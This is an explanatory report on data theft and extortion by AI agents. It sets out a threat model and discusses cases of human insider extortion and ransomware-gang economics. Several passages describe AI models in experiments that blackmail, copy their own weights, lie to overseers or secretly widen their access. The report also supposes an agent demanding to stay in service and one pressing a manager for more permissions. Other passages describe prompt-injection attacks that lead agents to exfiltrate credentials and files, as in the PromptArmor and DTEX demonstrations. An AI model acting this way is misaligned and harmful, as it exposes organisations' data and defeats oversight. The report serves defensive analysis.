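# Data theft and extortion by AI agents with network access

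## The threat and the access it starts from

In data-theft extortion, someone copies an organisation's confidential data and demands money or some other concession for not publishing or selling it. Unlike the more familiar form of ransomware, it leaves the victim's systems running, and the pressure comes entirely from what the thief could disclose. Criminal gangs and disgruntled employees have practised it for years, and AI agents are a newer source of the threat. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Companies now connect such agents to mail, files, customer records and source code so that they can do office work, which gives them the same access a data thief needs.

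NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding, the software that gives the model its tools. The model receives a goal in words and writes out an action, such as opening a document or searching a mailbox. The scaffolding performs the action and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next action, and the loop repeats. If something fails, the agent can try another route. Cisco Talos, the threat-research arm of the network company Cisco, ranks this checking and retrying as the most important of an agent's abilities. Agents are awkward for security teams because, as Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, harm can come from a combination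 of actions that are each permitted. For example, opening a customer file and sending an email are both routine, but together they can leak the file's contents.

A threat model describes how a particular harm could happen, including who would cause it, what they can reach at the outset, which steps they must complete, and where a defender could interrupt them. The threat model for data theft and extortion by an AI agent has four parts. The first is access, which means the agent can open the data through an employee's account or its own. The second is collection and staging, in which the agent finds the valuable material and gathers it in one place. The third is exfiltration, the security term for moving the copy out of the organisation without permission. The fourth is the threat, a demand backed by enough leverage that refusing would harm the victim more than giving in.

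Each link depends on the ones before it, so the probability of the whole chain is a product:

P(extortion) = P(access) × P(collection, given access) × P(transfer out, given both) × P(threat, given all three)

Because no factor can exceed 1, the product cannot exceed the smallest factor. For illustration, if the first three links each had a 90% chance and the threat had a 5% chance, the whole chain would have a chance of under 4%.

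That ceiling applies only to extortion. The victim has suffered a data breach as soon as the copy is outside, whether or not a demand follows. The ceiling also applies only to a single attempt. A company that runs an agent on a million tasks a year should expect about a hundred completed chains even if the chance per task is one in 10,000. The four links can also be split between parties, so an agent might take the data and a person might write the demand.

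### Whose aim the agent serves

The same agent, with the same access, could carry out these steps for different parties, and evidence about one party is often weak evidence about another.

An outsider can use an agent as a tool. The attacker runs it on their own computers and points it at a victim. It starts with no access, so the agent or its owner has to break in or obtain a login. Cisco Talos reports that malicious actors already work this way. The evidence on this kind of attacker comes from cyber ranges (simulated company networks where evaluators test attack skills) and from criminal cases in which agents did much of the work. This evidence measures what an agent can do under instruction, not whether it would steal anything unasked.

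Someone can also turn a company's own agent against it, such as an employee who asks for data they have no right to take, or a stranger who plants instructions in text the agent will read. The agent already has access, which is the hardest thing for an outsider to get. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies in five countries, warns that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent as an insider, using its legitimate access to take data out while the agent appears to work normally. Demonstrations on commercial products are relevant here. So is the long record of employees who stole data by hand, because an employee who directs an agent has the same reasons to steal and faces the same law enforcement.

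Finally, the agent may pursue aims that neither its developer nor its user intended, which researchers call misalignment. The evidence here is mainly experiments on whether models resort to blackmail or try to copy their own weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. The closest real incident is the July 2026 theft from Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, though how close depends on what the agents had been asked to do.

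NIST's notice similarly separates attacks through adversarial data from the risk that an uncompromised model may still pursue misaligned objectives, and it excludes the misuse of agents for cyberattacks as a different subject. In practice these categories can overlap, and a defender who considers only a scheming AI acting alone will miss threats that involve others. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes checking the safety argument for "RobotCorp", a research exercise about a scheming AI, against British guidance on human insiders. The check revealed two surprising omissions. The argument had ignored the possibility that an AI might influence or train a malicious employee, and the possibility that it might open company systems to another hostile party.

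### What an ordinary employee's access contains

Employee-level access means the files, mail, applications and network connections that an ordinary member of staff can use without special privileges. This access is often of limited use for sabotaging a network, but it may be enough for extortion because ordinary staff handle customer lists, contracts and private correspondence. How much an agent can reach depends on the job the access is meant for.

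One example is a sales assistant, an agent that runs on an employee's computer and helps with customers. *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* (Borah, 2026) describes one such product, Anthropic's Claude Cowork, as a local agent that reads the employee's files, browses the web through the employee's logged-in sessions and connects to whatever company systems the employee can reach. CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat* reported in June 2026 that the security company DTEX had tested the same product and found that it could access shared company documents, email, the customer database and any other file on the user's machine. An agent like this seldom needs to find a password because the employee has already logged in, though it may come across some in old messages and documents. It can also send data out by design, since a sales assistant would be of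 little use if it could not write to people outside the company.

A coding agent reads source code, technical documents and bug reports, some of which strangers may have written. It is more likely than the sales assistant to come across stored keys, because programmers use them to reach databases and cloud services. A key is a string of characters that one program uses to prove its identity to another. The agent can send data out through web requests or by publishing code, which is a normal part of its work. Willison's collection of posts tagged “lethal-trifecta” includes a 2025 demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor, in which text on a web page led Google's coding tool Antigravity to gather credentials and code from a user's workspace and send them to an outside site.

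Inside an AI laboratory the agent is again a programmer, but the code trains and runs AI models. The trade outlet SecurityBrief New Zealand, reporting on how OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents, notes that such systems are getting tools, repositories and workflows that resemble those of human staff. An agent might then be able to reach the keys to the company's computing clusters. The most valuable data might be model weights, which anyone with a copy and enough computers can run. Whether an agent can reach the weights depends on how the laboratory divides its systems, and so does egress, the network traffic that leaves a protected area. A laboratory can restrict egress far more tightly than a sales department can, because research code requires less communication with customers.

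Specialists disagree over how much access agents working inside AI companies will end up with. In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* (2025), Shlegeris reports that security staff at AI companies often imagine agents working through small, locked-down systems, much as a social network limits its users to a few buttons. He expects this to fail because an agent doing an engineer's job will need an engineer's wide and fine-grained access, though he is not sure he is right. Several readers replied that companies already divide human staff into roles with separate permissions and could do the same with agents. One guessed that a fifth of the access would yield four fifths of the benefit. The reply is sensible, but companies may not act on it, because dividing agents by role takes more work than using a single all-purpose agent.

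The six agencies' guidance gives examples of over-broad permission, including a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. In a longer hypothetical, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent gains all of that access, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which rules out giving a sales assistant full access to the customer database.

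Cisco Talos sets a less strict standard. It says a company should fit an agent's access to its role, just as it would not give a new employee access to all its data, so that a compromised agent exposes no more than a compromised user would. This is good advice for limiting sabotage or the spread of an intrusion, but it helps less against extortion, because the data one user can reach may already be enough to bargain with.

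### Planted instructions and the way out

Prompt injection is the main way for a stranger to direct someone else's agent. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. NIST calls the result agent hijacking. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the attack works because a language model receives its user's request and the text of the page it is summarising as one sequence of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and cannot reliably use an instruction's source to decide how much weight to give it. Willison, a programmer, coined the term "prompt injection" after an older attack on databases that also mixes trusted and untrusted input.

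Willison's "trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. An agent that has all three is vulnerable to data theft by anyone who can get text in front of it. Without private data, there is nothing worth stealing; without untrusted content, an attacker has no way to give the agent instructions; and without an outward channel, a hijacked agent may still collect the data but cannot send it out. A product can combine all three without anyone intending it, since users like to connect tools from different makers. Sometimes a single tool is enough. Willison cites a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public comments, read private code, and publish changes.

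By June 2025 he could list 17 products or features in which researchers had shown this type of theft, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot a few weeks before he wrote. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which data could leave. That channel was the easier part of the attack to block, and the models remained as easy to trick as before.

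Filters that try to recognise malicious instructions are a weaker remedy. Some products advertise catching 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, someone who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a filter that learns from failures would do better. But an attacker who can send email for free can try far more than 20 times.

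The trifecta applies only to attacks by outsiders. An employee who directs the agent, or a misaligned model, can steal data without any planted text if the agent has private data and an outward channel. A company that carefully screens everything its agents read has therefore addressed only one of the ways its own agent could steal data.

### DTEX's timed demonstration

DTEX's *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity*, the advisory behind the CyberScoop report, shows how little an employee would need to do to steal data with an AI agent. DTEX researchers gave Claude Cowork two jobs that an employee planning a theft might give it, one involving sales information and an email, the other a set of files. According to CyberScoop, simple requests were enough, with no back-and-forth, and the tests exploited no software flaw. The agent used access it legitimately had. The longer job took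 24 minutes and the shorter one took 10.

Alex Desmond, DTEX's director of insider threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the sequence of steps in an attack now takes 10 to 30 minutes, down from "a couple of hours" six months earlier. The recent figure is based on two timed runs. The earlier figure is a remark in an interview, and neither the article nor the advisory includes the task, model or number of trials behind it. Desmond introduced the comparison while discussing criminals who break in and deploy ransomware, which is a different task from preparing files on a machine the attacker is already logged in to. A fall of that size is plausible given how quickly agents have improved, but Desmond's comparison does not measure it.

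The demonstration also covers less of the attack chain than its publicity implies. DTEX writes that agents can survey a system, gather data, move it out and cover their tracks in under half an hour, but the same document says that the researchers did not aim to complete the full sequence of an insider attack. The file job included a transfer, but the email job ended with an unsent draft. Nobody made a demand, and no defender tried to intervene. DTEX sells software for detecting insider threats, and the first countermeasure on its list is to buy its own AI product. None of this makes the timings wrong, and they are useful because they show that access, collection and at least the preparation for transfer can happen within an hour. A security team that reviews its alerts the next morning would be too late to prevent those steps.

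DTEX also found that agents usually run under the employee's own account, which makes it hard to tell the person's actions from the software's. CyberScoop adds that if the company keeps no record of the instructions its agents receive, investigators may never learn whether the agent malfunctioned or did what someone told it to, which would leave them unable to say who was behind a theft.

### Whether a misaligned model is an insider

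An insider usually means someone who uses authorised access to do harm. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argue that AI models in sensitive posts meet this definition and that the US government should treat them as insiders. Three of the memorandum's four authors work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the fourth works at the AI Policy Network.

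American policy describes insider threat as harm done through authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly", so a careless employee counts as well as a spy. Pistillo and colleagues reason that such a threat needs only two elements, access and actions that can damage security, and they present evidence of both in AI models. They point out that models now run on the Department of War's classified networks, that its platform GenAI.mil has had more than 1.3 million users, and that agents built there by staff may work with highly sensitive unclassified data. They also cite research in which models leaked information, blackmailed, sabotaged tasks, tried to copy themselves elsewhere, lied to overseers or secretly widened their own access. They conclude that the risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human insiders. Most existing rules define an insider as a person, so programmes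 for vetting and monitoring insiders may not cover models at all, and Pistillo and colleagues suggest that this could make the risk from AI greater than the risk from people.

The point about coverage seems right and requires no unusual assumptions. An agent might send a confidential file to the wrong address, as a careless clerk might, and somebody should be watching for that. Extortion is harder to fit into the argument. The broad definition makes the case easy for the first three links, because people leak data by accident, but it doesn't help with the last, because hardly anyone issues a ransom demand by accident. For that link the memorandum has to rely on the experiments, and Pistillo and colleagues themselves say that misbehaviour in controlled adversarial tests does not necessarily mean that models will behave that way once deployed.

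"Functionally indistinguishable" also obscures differences that affect which defences work. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) gives the fullest comparison of human and AI insiders. Paul Martin formerly headed the British government's protective-security agency, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They find that much of what describes human insiders also applies to AI systems. Both can differ in how much access they have, whether an outside party directs them, how well they conceal their actions and when they turn against the organisation. Employees tend to accumulate permissions as they change jobs, and an agent can accumulate them too, perhaps by telling a manager that it cannot finish its work otherwise. Most known human insiders turned after they were hired, and a model that was trustworthy when first deployed might also change with new data or altered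 instructions.

The vetting used for job applicants works poorly on AI models, which have no debts or criminal record to check. Martin and Mercer offer only loose substitutes, such as testing a model's honesty and knowing where its training data came from. But models are easier to test than applicants in one respect, because a tester can quickly put the same system through a very large number of trials.

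Fear of punishment is a larger gap, because an agent has no career or liberty to lose. Companies can fire an employee who probes their defences, or have them arrested, and Shlegeris notes that this stops human insiders from trying repeatedly until something works. Martin and Mercer therefore aim deterrence at the outsiders who might insert or manipulate an agent, which does nothing about a misaligned model with no outsider behind it. The gap is especially wide for extortion, because making a demand means coming forward, and the prospect of getting caught is much of what restrains a human thief at that point.

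Speed weakens a different set of controls. Companies commonly require a second person to approve a sensitive action, and one of Shlegeris's readers observed that this protects them partly by slowing everything down, since it is hard to do major damage slowly. A ten-minute theft gives colleagues little time to question what is happening. Companies can address this by making the agent wait, but they lose some of the convenience they deployed it for.

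Companies guard against insiders with human reviews and approvals, which is practical because they have far fewer engineers than users. Shlegeris argues that agents inside AI companies pose the difficulties of both groups, since they need an insider's access and may be as numerous as outsiders. Copies of one model also share their faults, so when one of a hundred agents misbehaves, all of them have to change. Another reader contrasts this with dismissing one bad developer out of a hundred, which loses the company 1% of its team. Copies are also less suited to supervising each other. Requiring two employees to sign a payment is a safeguard because their interests differ, and it is doubtful whether two copies of one model have different interests in any useful sense.

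Some practitioners reject the comparison between AI agents and insiders. One reader with an IT background told Shlegeris that AI is a tool, the next step after scripts and macros, and that calling it an insider misunderstands how companies have always managed internal risk. This is largely correct for an agent that an employee or a stranger has misdirected, because the remedy is to limit what the agent can reach, whatever one calls it. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among the organisations that responded to NIST that agents bring new threats and that established security principles still apply but need adapting.

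A misaligned agent differs most from a human insider in motive. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) contrasts traditional insider threats, which depend on human motivation and limited attention, with agents that can act for long periods under valid credentials and need no human intent. These traits make an agent a more dangerous instrument, but they do not give it a reason to steal, let alone to demand payment. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* similarly concedes that the routes to harm through scheming may never materialise if an agent has no motivation. An employee who directs an agent does have a motive, and there are court records of employees' motives and how they acted on them, but none for models.

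## How employees have stolen data and used it for extortion

Employees and contractors have carried out every step of data theft and extortion by hand, from opening the files to demanding a ransom. The best evidence comes from American prosecutions, a regulatory filing by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and government warnings about North Korean workers. None of these accounts describes an AI agent taking the data, but they show how much a thief can do with the access a job provides, how long the copying can go unnoticed, and what exposes the thief.

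### Two employees who made the demand themselves

Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer at Ubiquiti, a New York maker of wireless equipment. He also administered its cloud accounts, which gave him far more access than an ordinary employee. In December 2020, while interviewing for a job elsewhere, he downloaded gigabytes of confidential data, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2023 press release *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*, which refers to Ubiquiti only as "Company-1". He altered logs to hide his activity and tried to make colleagues look responsible.

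Ubiquiti discovered the breach and assigned a team that included Sharp to repair the damage. In January 2021, while doing that work, he wrote to the company as an anonymous hacker and demanded 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million. In exchange, he offered to return the files and identify a weakness in the company's systems. The company refused, and he published some of the files.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*, Sharp masked his internet address with a commercial service, but a brief outage at his home during the theft revealed the real one. FBI agents searched his house on 24 March 2021, about three months after the theft. He told them he had not used the masking service before the breach, but they produced a record of him buying it in July 2020.

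Sharp then posed as a whistleblower and gave journalists a false story about an outside hacker. Ubiquiti's share price fell by about 20%, erasing more than $4 billion in market value, about 2,000 times the ransom. Prosecutors say only that the fall followed the articles, so some of it may have had other causes. Sharp pleaded guilty in February 2023, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to pay about $1.6 million in restitution.

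Cameron Curry's access was much closer to an ordinary employee's. He was a data analyst at Brightly Software, a Siemens-owned company, on a contract of about six months that let him open personnel and corporate records. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Charlotte Man For Cyber Extortion Scheme* (2026) says he formed his plan when he learned that the company would not renew his contract. Starting on 11 December 2023, he sent more than 60 emails to staff and executives under the name "Loot", demanding $2.5 million in cryptocurrency.

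CyberScoop's *Tech contractor for Brightly Software sentenced to 2 years in prison* reports that Curry started sending the emails immediately after his last day. He attached screenshots of spreadsheets with employees' personal details and threatened to release the payroll, which he said showed unequal pay. He presented the extortion as a campaign for salary transparency and offered to tell employees how to bring discrimination claims. He also threatened to report the breach to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which requires public companies to disclose serious cyberattacks quickly.

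Neither source mentions any alarm before the first email. The company called the FBI on 14 December, and about a month later it paid $7,540.92, or 0.3% of the demand. Curry had opened the account for the ransom with his own details and linked it to debit cards belonging to his mother and sister. The FBI searched his home on 24 January 2024, just over six weeks after the first email.

The court case took much longer. Curry first pleaded guilty in Washington, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Pleads Guilty to Trying to Extort Millions of Dollars*. But prosecutors had wrongly said that Brightly's headquarters were in that city, and the case moved to North Carolina. A jury there convicted him on six counts in March 2026, and in August the judge sentenced him to two years out of a possible twelve.

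### Outsiders who paid for an employee's access

The people who tried to extort Coinbase got their data by bribing its support staff. Coinbase (2025) reported to the SEC that an unknown sender emailed it on 11 May 2025, demanding money in exchange for not publishing customer information and internal documents. The sender had apparently paid several contractors or employees outside the United States to collect data from systems they used in their jobs. The data included names, addresses, images of identity documents, account balances and transaction histories. The staff could not access passwords, private keys or customers' money.

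A proposed class action alleges that an employee of the outsourcing firm TaskUs and an accomplice recruited colleagues from September 2024 to January 2025 to photograph customer accounts for $200 a picture, and that team leaders took part (Fortune, 2025). The employee allegedly took as many as 200 pictures on some days and had data on more than 10,000 customers on her phone. At that rate she would have earned $40,000 in a day, which is hard to believe over a long period, so either the buyers did not pay for every picture or one of the figures is too high. Coinbase put the number of affected customers at more than 69,000.

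Before the emailed demand arrived, Coinbase's monitoring had detected support staff opening records without a business reason. The company had dismissed them and warned the customers whose data they might have seen. It concluded that these incidents belonged to a single campaign only after it received the email. The monitoring identified individual thieves but did not stop the data from leaving the company.

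How long the thieves had access is also disputed. A breach notice dated the theft to 26 December 2024. A security researcher, quoted by the cryptocurrency critic Molly White, mocked the notice and posted an excerpt from one customer's account with dates from 7 to 10 February 2025. The researcher also said that several insiders had provided access over a long period. If the excerpt is genuine, the copying continued for at least six weeks after the date in the notice.

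The thieves also used the data to pose as Coinbase employees and persuade customers to send them cryptocurrency. Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach* promises to reimburse those customers. The company refused the $20 million demand and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the attackers' arrest and conviction. It estimated that remediation and reimbursement would cost between $180 million and $400 million. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) reported the arrest of a former support agent that December.

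At Coinbase, the people with access did not have to threaten anyone, so they avoided the riskiest part of the job. In a more recent case, a professional ransomware negotiator named Martino passed his clients' confidential information to the gangs attacking them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The gangs already had something to threaten his clients with, and his information helped them judge how much more they could demand. The department reports that he pleaded guilty to an extortion conspiracy in April 2026 and that the authorities have seized $10 million of his assets.

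### North Korean workers who threatened their employers

North Korea places IT workers in foreign companies under false identities, mainly to earn salaries for the state. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fourteen North Korean Nationals Indicted* describes two linked companies that employed at least 130 such workers and brought in at least $88 million over about six years. Prosecutors allege that in "multiple instances" workers also stole source code or other sensitive information and threatened to leak it unless the employer paid. When one employer refused to pay, the worker published its data, causing hundreds of thousands of dollars in damage.

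The Record's *The latest in North Korea's fake IT worker scheme* describes a 2024 case, investigated by the security firm Secureworks, in which a contractor copied proprietary data almost immediately after starting work. The company later dismissed him for poor performance, but there is no sign that it had noticed the theft. It then received emails with samples of the stolen files and a six-figure demand in cryptocurrency. Business Insider adds that the job had lasted four months and that Secureworks would not discuss whether the company paid.

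*North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025), a public warning the FBI issued in January 2025, describes workers who copied company code to personal accounts on code-hosting and cloud-storage services and held stolen code hostage after their employers discovered them. The security firm Sophos calls extortion a secondary source of income for these workers and considers it a particular danger after a dismissal. A joint government alert published by the FBI in July 2026 still listed them as an insider threat.

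New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre disclosed a similar case in September 2026. According to News Wire's *North Korean worker used fake ID to get remote IT job* (2026), an AI-written summary of the agency's annual report, a large business grew suspicious of a remote contractor's identity papers and contacted the agency and the police, who traced the worker to North Korea. A New Zealander had been receiving and operating the company's laptop on the worker's behalf. When the business ended the contract and refused to pay for the work, the contractor claimed to have commercially sensitive information and threatened to release it. The summary does not establish whether the contractor had any. An employer in that position has to decide how to respond without knowing what, if anything, was taken, and good records of which files the contractor opened would help it judge the claim.

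### Thieves who did not make threats

Many insiders who steal valuable data never contact the victim. In March 2024 the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, with stealing the company's AI technology. He was allegedly working in secret with two companies based in China (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). The charges concern theft to benefit a competitor and involve no ransom.

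Peter Williams, a general manager at an American defence contractor, sold components of secret hacking tools to a Russian broker rather than using them for extortion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* records that the judge also ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million.

An extortion demand reveals the theft, whereas a spy or a seller benefits when the victim doesn't know about it. Trade secrets also lose much of their value to a buyer once they are public. Anyone who steals AI technology therefore has good reasons to keep quiet, and having valuable data and a willing thief does not make extortion likely. Payroll records and customers' identity documents are different because exposing them embarrasses or harms the people in them. The next section describes how gangs exploit that.

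### How the thefts came to light

In the extortion cases, employers had given access to the people who took the data, but only Sharp had administrator privileges. Most of them used everyday tools, such as a phone camera, webmail or a personal storage account. The timing of the thefts varied more.

| Case | Copying | Demand | What the company knew before the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, Ubiquiti | December 2020 | January 2021 | A breach had occurred, culprit unknown |
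| Curry, Brightly | Between August and December 2023 | From 11 December 2023 | No reported warning |
| Support staff, Coinbase | September 2024 to January 2025, according to the complaint | 11 May 2025 | Some staff had opened records without a reason |
| Contractor, Secureworks case | Mid-2024, soon after starting | After dismissal | Poor performance |
| Contractor, New Zealand | Not public | After dismissal | Suspicious identity papers |

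An employee's departure predicts the extortion demand better than it predicts the copying, although security advice often concentrates on employees who are about to leave. Most of these cases involved a departure, but the contractor in the Secureworks case took the data at the start of the job and used it at the end, and the Coinbase staff were not leaving when they took their pictures. A company that starts watching employees closely when they hand in their notice would have had some chance of catching Curry, but very little chance of catching the others.

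Detecting a theft and identifying the thief were also separate problems. Ubiquiti knew about its breach but didn't know that an employee helping to repair it was the culprit. Coinbase identified several culprits but didn't recognize that they were part of the same campaign. For Brightly and the employer in the Secureworks case, the extortion demand seems to have been the first sign that data was missing, when it was too late to stop the theft.

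These cases don't establish how common insider extortion is. An FBI official quoted in the announcement of the North Korean indictments spoke of thousands of workers, but "multiple instances" of extortion among them is too vague to yield a rate. Known cases are also more likely to involve thieves who made mistakes and companies that went to the police, because a case may never come to light if the thief leaves no trace or the victim pays quietly. According to News Wire, New Zealand's agency warns that its figures for financial losses include only what victims choose to report. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from Sharp and Curry that insiders who attempt extortion are usually careless or that their victims usually refuse to pay in full.

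### Which signs an agent would share

Some of the signs in these cases would also appear if an AI agent copied the data. The most useful sign is access that the work does not require, which is how Coinbase caught the bribed staff. A company can check for this in an AI agent if it records both the agent's instructions and the files it opens. This should work well for an agent that answers support requests, because each record it opens ought to belong to a customer who has asked for help. It will work less well for a general office assistant, whose user might reasonably ask it to read almost anything.

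An agent's transfers to outside accounts would also look much like an employee's. The FBI advises companies to check their network logs for data moving to shared drives, cloud accounts and private code repositories. It also acknowledges that software developers often copy company code to their own accounts, so this sign will produce false alarms for coding agents as it does for programmers. An agent is easier to watch than the Coinbase staff were in one respect. It can't photograph the screen with a phone, and anything it copies has to pass through computers and networks that a company can log.

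Warning signs that depend on a person's working life do not apply to a model acting on its own. Sharp was looking for another job, Curry knew his contract was ending, and the North Korean workers made their threats after their employers had found them out or dismissed them. A personnel department hears about most of these events and can alert the security team. The nearest equivalent for a model is a plan to replace or retrain it, and only experiments could show whether that would provoke a threat. The warning signs for North Korean workers, which The Record says include avoiding video calls and repeatedly changing bank details, have no equivalent in an agent the company installed itself.

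Vetting traditionally looks for money troubles, but even with human employees this would not have helped much in these cases. The prosecutors' accounts of Sharp and Curry mention no debts, and Sharp was very well paid. Bribery has a closer counterpart in AI agents, which is prompt injection. An outsider who might have paid a support worker for customer records could try it on an AI support agent, and the evidence would then be in the text the agent had read rather than in someone's bank account.

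All the human warning signs still apply when an employee directs the agent. If an agent had gathered the payroll data for Curry, his contract would still have ended on the same day, and he would still have needed an account to receive the ransom. The agent would mainly have made the theft faster. DTEX's test runs took less than half an hour, whereas the Coinbase staff allegedly spent months taking pictures, which gave monitoring systems many chances to detect them.

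Investigators caught Sharp and Curry through a home internet connection, a purchase record and a family's debit cards. A misaligned model has none of these, and if it demanded a concession such as staying in service, rather than money, it would not need a payment account either. Investigators would then depend almost entirely on the company's own records of what the model had read, written and sent.

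## How extortion gangs turn stolen data into payment

Cameron Curry demanded $2.5 million and received about $7,500. Professional extortion gangs usually do better because they have experienced negotiators, websites for publishing stolen data, and a record of earlier attacks that new victims can look up. Even so, most of their victims now refuse to pay.

### From locked systems to stolen files

Ransomware attackers first made money by encrypting a victim's files and selling the key needed to read them. In *Ransomware Under Pressure*, an analysis of Google's casework, Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues (2026) write that from 2018 many criminals turned to breaking into networks and deploying ransomware there.

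Gangs later began copying files before encrypting them, so they could still pressure victims who were able to restore their systems from backups. Coveware, which handles extortion cases for victims, says in *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) that this worked very well at first. It recalls that companies could not tell what the thieves had taken, regulators were still adapting to the rules on reporting breaches, and many companies paid to make the problem go away.

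Some gangs then stopped encrypting victims' files and relied on stolen data alone. In 2021 a gang called CL0P stole data from more than 100 organisations that used the same file-transfer product. Coveware estimates that close to 25% of them paid and that CL0P probably earned tens of millions of dollars. That implies about 25 payments averaging very roughly a million dollars each. The means of breaking in had reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars.

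Theft alone has since become much more common. In CyberScoop's *The ransomware economy is shifting toward straight-up data extortion*, Bavi Sadayappan of Google said that incidents involving only data-theft extortion grew from around 2% of the financially motivated incidents Google observed in 2020 to more than 15% in 2025. Ransomware was still about twice as common, at 31% of incidents in 2025, down from 39% a year earlier. Google's published analysis covers only intrusions in which attackers deployed ransomware. Google suspected that the attackers had also stolen data in 77% of those intrusions in 2025, up from 57% in 2024.

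Other companies report quite different figures. *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 750 cases handled in 2025 by Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Encryption appeared in 78% of its extortion cases that year, down from between 89% and 96% in the previous four years. The share involving data theft stayed between 53% and 60% throughout, so Unit 42 saw encryption become less common without theft becoming more common. Unit 42's *Out of the Crypt* cites the insurer Resilience, which found that extortion without encryption rose from 49% of incidents in the first half of 2025 to 65% in the second. Much of the gap between Google's 15% and Resilience's 65% probably comes from which incidents each percentage is based on, since Google counts all financially motivated intrusions, including those without extortion.

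Dropping encryption makes sense for the attackers. According to Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), a report on cases handled by its subsidiary Coveware, encrypting files takes a lot of computing and can set off alarms, whereas copying them can blend in with normal traffic. More victims can also now restore their files from backup. Sadayappan and colleagues cite earlier Unit 42 figures in which 11% of ransomware victims could do so in 2022 and nearly half could in 2024.

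The shift from disrupting systems to only stealing data could reverse, though. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) predicts that some gangs will return to disruption because income from theft alone is so unpredictable. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's subsidiary Mandiant, reports that ransomware gangs are already attacking backups.

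### How long the theft takes

In the median Unit 42 case, two days passed between the break-in and the confirmed theft of data. The fastest quarter of intrusions reached that point in 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes in 2024. Palo Alto Networks' summary of the findings, *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), attributes the speedup to AI. That may be partly right, but according to the full report, much of the attackers' use of AI takes place on their own machines, where Unit 42 cannot see it. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. The speedup could also come from attackers logging in with stolen passwords, as many now do, because that would be faster than breaking through defenses.

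In Mandiant's investigations, the median time from break-in to detection was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The two companies investigated different cases, so the difference between their medians would be unreliable. But a victim who takes two weeks to notice an intruder will usually do so after the data has been stolen.

Some gangs try to buy access from insiders instead of breaking in. Veeam reports that in 2025 a member of the Medusa gang offered a BBC employee 15% of a future ransom, and later 25%, for access through his work computer.

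### From the first message to the leak site

The gang begins the extortion by sending the victim a few of the stolen files, or screenshots of them, as proof. Some gangs take a sample to the victim's clients first so that the clients will press the victim to pay. Proof matters because criminals sometimes invent or exaggerate thefts, or present old ones as new, and Sadayappan and colleagues found numerous cases of this. Even a genuine sample shows only that the sender has those files, so Veeam wants companies to be able to work out for themselves what left their systems.

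That takes time, which they don't have under a deadline. Unit 42 describes gangs exploiting legal deadlines too. An American rule gives listed companies four days to disclose a serious incident, and a European rule gives 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. A company may have to decide whether to pay before its investigators know what the thieves took.

Unit 42 reports that the median opening demand in 2025 was $1.5 million, and the median payment among victims who paid was $500,000. When the two sides negotiated, the final payment was typically 61% below the first demand. Gangs appear to research what a victim can afford. The median demand was 0.55% of the victim's estimated annual revenue, down from 2% the year before.

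In October 2026, someone leaked thousands of internal messages from the Silent Ransom Group, showing the gang's side of its negotiations. The group is based in Russia, steals from American law firms and has largely given up encryption. Martin (2026), in *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms*, reports that the gang tracked its victims as a sales department tracks customers, from "chat" to "offer" to "contract" and finally "gold". The "agents" in the title are people the gang recruited through job adverts to get into offices. In one negotiation, the gang mocked an opening offer of $100,000 as "missing a zero". Later entries listed $500,000, then $1.5 million, and finally a contract for $6 million.

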